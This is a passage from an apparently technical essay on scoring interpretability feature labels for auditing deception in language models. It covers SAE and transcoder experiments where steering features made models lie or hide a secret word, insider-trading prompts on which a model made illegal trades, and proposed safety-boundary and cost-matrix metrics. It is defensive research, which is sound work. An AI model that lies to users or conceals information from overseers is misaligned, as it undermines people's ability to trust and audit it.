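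The failed steering doesn't show whether the labels were wrong, since a feature can track lying without causing it. Two features were exceptions. When the researchers amplified one labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", the model produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Only one feature, "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The first label may still be accurate, but searching the labels for deception would not have found that feature.

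To test whether the SAEs contained useful information that the labels missed, the researchers gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading. Without using the labels, they compared its SAE activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups largely separated in plots. But making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features that differed most, with labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", could simply reflect that one group of responses contained trades.

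*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) is better evidence that SAE features retain information about lying. It compared deception detectors trained on Gemma 2 27B's ordinary activations with detectors trained on SAE features from the same layer. The SAE detectors did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. But such a detector can combine many features, so this doesn't show that any single feature deserves the label "lie".

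### Secrets in a transcoder

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) also reports a feature about secrets. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce a component's output from its input, which makes it easier to trace how features affect one another. The study used existing transcoders for Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

They wrote 100 prompts in which the model learns a secret word, is supposed to keep it hidden, and then has to respond when a user asks for it. They counted withholding the word as deception. To find the features involved, they:

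1. Traced how features influence one another on the way to the model's answer.
2. Started from words in the prompt such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential", and followed the connections to features related to secrecy, concealment or negation.
3. Strengthened or weakened each of these features by five times its original activation.
4. Kept the feature if this changed whether the model revealed the word.

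This produced a list of 112 features. When the researchers weakened the ten that appeared most often, the model revealed the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Strengthening them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, so the effect may have been partly disruption.

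Of the ten features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" fed into the most others. Weakening these two made the model reveal the word every time, compared with an average of 45.8% of the time for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. Strengthening them made it withhold the word 17.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the other pairs. Lim and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both differences. Ranking against only 28 pairs can't produce a p-value below about 0.03, so it is unclear how they got this figure, though the differences are large.

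Only two labels on the list contain "deception", and neither belongs to the ten most common features. No label contains "lie". An auditor who searched for these words would have missed the features that mattered most. The list also includes labels such as "reveal", "disclosure" and "unveiling", which suggest the opposite of concealment but would still have been useful clues.

But the labels may have been right. Keeping a password private on request is confidentiality, and often what a model should do, so "secrets/confidentiality" may describe that feature correctly, with "deception" being the near miss. The search also began with words about secrecy, so it was likely to find features with labels about secrecy. Like the game, the experiment needs prompts in which the model lies without any mention of secrets, and others in which it discusses secrets openly.

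The list also shows how unreliable exact matching is for free-text labels. Feature 95840 appears three times, as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Two other features appear twice, so the 112 entries cover only 108 features. Twenty-nine entries share the label "secret", so an auditor can't tell from the label how those features differ.

### Reporting safety-relevant features separately

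The simplest remedy is to choose a set of safety-relevant concepts before scoring and report the results for them separately. The scorer also needs a rule for which labels would prompt an auditor to investigate. Recall is the share of safety-relevant features whose labels would prompt an investigation, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other features whose labels would do the same.

Both numbers are necessary, because a program that labels everything "untruth" could get perfect recall. False alarms can outnumber correct detections when safety-relevant features are rare. In the example with 1,000 features, a method that finds all 20 safety-relevant ones with a false-alarm rate of 5% also flags 49 others for the auditor to check.

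Unlike a graded score, recall can give full credit to "untruth" and none to "fiction". But the recall estimate is less certain because the set is small. If a method finds 15 of 20 safety-relevant features, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 53% to 89%. Even finding all 20 is compatible with a true recall below 90%.

### Giving no credit across a safety boundary

Scorers could keep partial credit but give none when the proposed label and the reference fall on opposite sides of a safety boundary. The table applies this rule to the 1,000 features, assuming that every wrong label on the 20 safety-relevant features falls outside the boundary and that no other wrong label crosses it.

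| Score | Original labels | All 20 corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Graded credit | 0.88 | 0.888 |
| Graded credit, none across the boundary | 0.868 | 0.888 |
| Recall on safety-relevant features | 0 | 1 |

With the boundary, correcting the 20 labels raises the score as much as it does under exact matching. The effect is still diluted, because those features make up only 2% of the average.

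It is hard to decide which side of the safety boundary a broad label belongs on. If the boundary encloses only "lie told to the user", both "fiction" and "untruth" lose all their credit for the lie feature. If it encloses every concept that includes such lies, "untruth" keeps its credit, but so does "communication" under any score that gives it some. With this wider boundary, the label "untruth" on a fiction feature would also get no credit, although that mistake only wastes some of the auditor's time. A scorer could avoid this by applying the boundary only when the reference label is safety-relevant, and reporting false alarms separately.

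A boundary also turns small disagreements into large differences in score. People may disagree, for example, about whether flattery or a bluff in a card game is safety-relevant, and a label's entire credit could depend on the answer.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Wu–Palmer, Lin and Jiang–Conrath are all symmetric, so labeling a lie feature "fiction" gets the same score as labeling a fiction feature "lie told to the user". For an auditor, the first mistake could hide a dangerous behavior, while the second wastes time. A cost matrix can assign the two mistakes different penalties. The penalties below are invented.

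| Correct label | "lie told to the user" | "untruth" | "fiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| fiction | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an explainer thinks that a feature tracks lies told to the user with probability $q$, and otherwise tracks fiction. The expected costs of the three labels are

$$C_{\text{lie}} = 2(1-q), \qquad C_{\text{untruth}} = 1+q, \qquad C_{\text{fiction}} = 10q$$

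"Fiction" has the lowest expected loss when $q$ is below 1/9, "untruth" when $q$ is between 1/9 and 1/3, and "lie told to the user" when $q$ is above 1/3. Under Wu–Palmer, "untruth" scores 0.50 in both cases and is never the best choice. At $q = 0.3$, for example, "fiction" has an expected Wu–Palmer score of 0.90, although its expected loss is more than twice that of "untruth".

A cost matrix has to reflect a particular use. Lanus and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mislabels a picture of a house cat. In a project about DNA, "dog" may be a worse mistake than "jaguar", because jaguars are more closely related to house cats. If the classifier monitors a trail camera for animal control, "jaguar" is probably worse. They suggest arranging the scoring tree by the effects of mistakes when these differ from biological relationships. In a tree made for an audit, "fiction" would be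 far from "lie told to the user", however similar their definitions.

Choosing the penalties is the main difficulty. Suppose one method labels all 20 lie features "fiction", for a total penalty of 200. Another labels them correctly but also labels 150 fiction features "lie told to the user", for a total penalty of 300. The first method scores better, but the second would score better if the penalty for missing a lie feature were 20 instead of 10. Researchers should show how the ranking changes over a range of plausible penalties. They also need to group the labels first, because there are too many pairs of labels to set a penalty for each.

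Reporting missing and extra information separately avoids having to decide how heavily to weight each. It also distinguishes "untruth", which is only vague, from "fiction", which also adds something false. But extra information isn't always dangerous. "Lie told to the user about a price" has more extra information than "fiction" and would still get an auditor's attention. Readers can use the two numbers to tell what kind of mistake a label makes, but someone still has to judge how much the mistake matters.

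### Who decides which features matter?

Someone could object that a safety boundary assumes what an audit is meant to find out. If auditors already knew which features tracked deception, they wouldn't need labels to find them.

People can draw the boundary between safety-relevant concepts and others before they look at any features. They can agree, for example, that lying to users matters. To test a labeling method, they then need only some features whose meanings they know, such as synthetic ones. Scoring without a boundary also means assuming that labeling a feature for lying as "fiction" is no worse than confusing two dog breeds, since both mistakes get the same credit when the labels are siblings at the same depth.

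The objection is stronger for features whose meanings nobody knows. Researchers can judge the relevance of these features without using the labels. For *SAFER* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators rated the safety relevance of features in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They rated each feature from 1 to 5 after seeing the tokens that activated it, the strength of the activations and the surrounding text. This prevents a bad label from influencing the rating, but unrepresentative examples can still distort it. If a lie feature's examples all come from made-up scenarios, an annotator could give it a low rating for the same reason that an explainer might label it "fiction". Researchers can also find candidates by comparing activations under truthful and deceptive instructions, as long as they check that the features respond to more than the instruction.

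Different methods of selecting safety-relevant features can also produce very different sets. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, filtering the labels with DeepSeek left 8,718 safety-related features that were active on one pool of data. The paper's scoring rule selected 54,390 on the same pool, out of 131,072 features in the SAE. The larger set may include many irrelevant features, and the smaller one may omit safety-relevant features with misleading labels.

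Auditors should therefore also check a random sample of the features outside their chosen set. Suppose they examine 300 and find none safety-relevant. At 95% confidence, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or more than 700 of the roughly 77,000 features outside the larger set.
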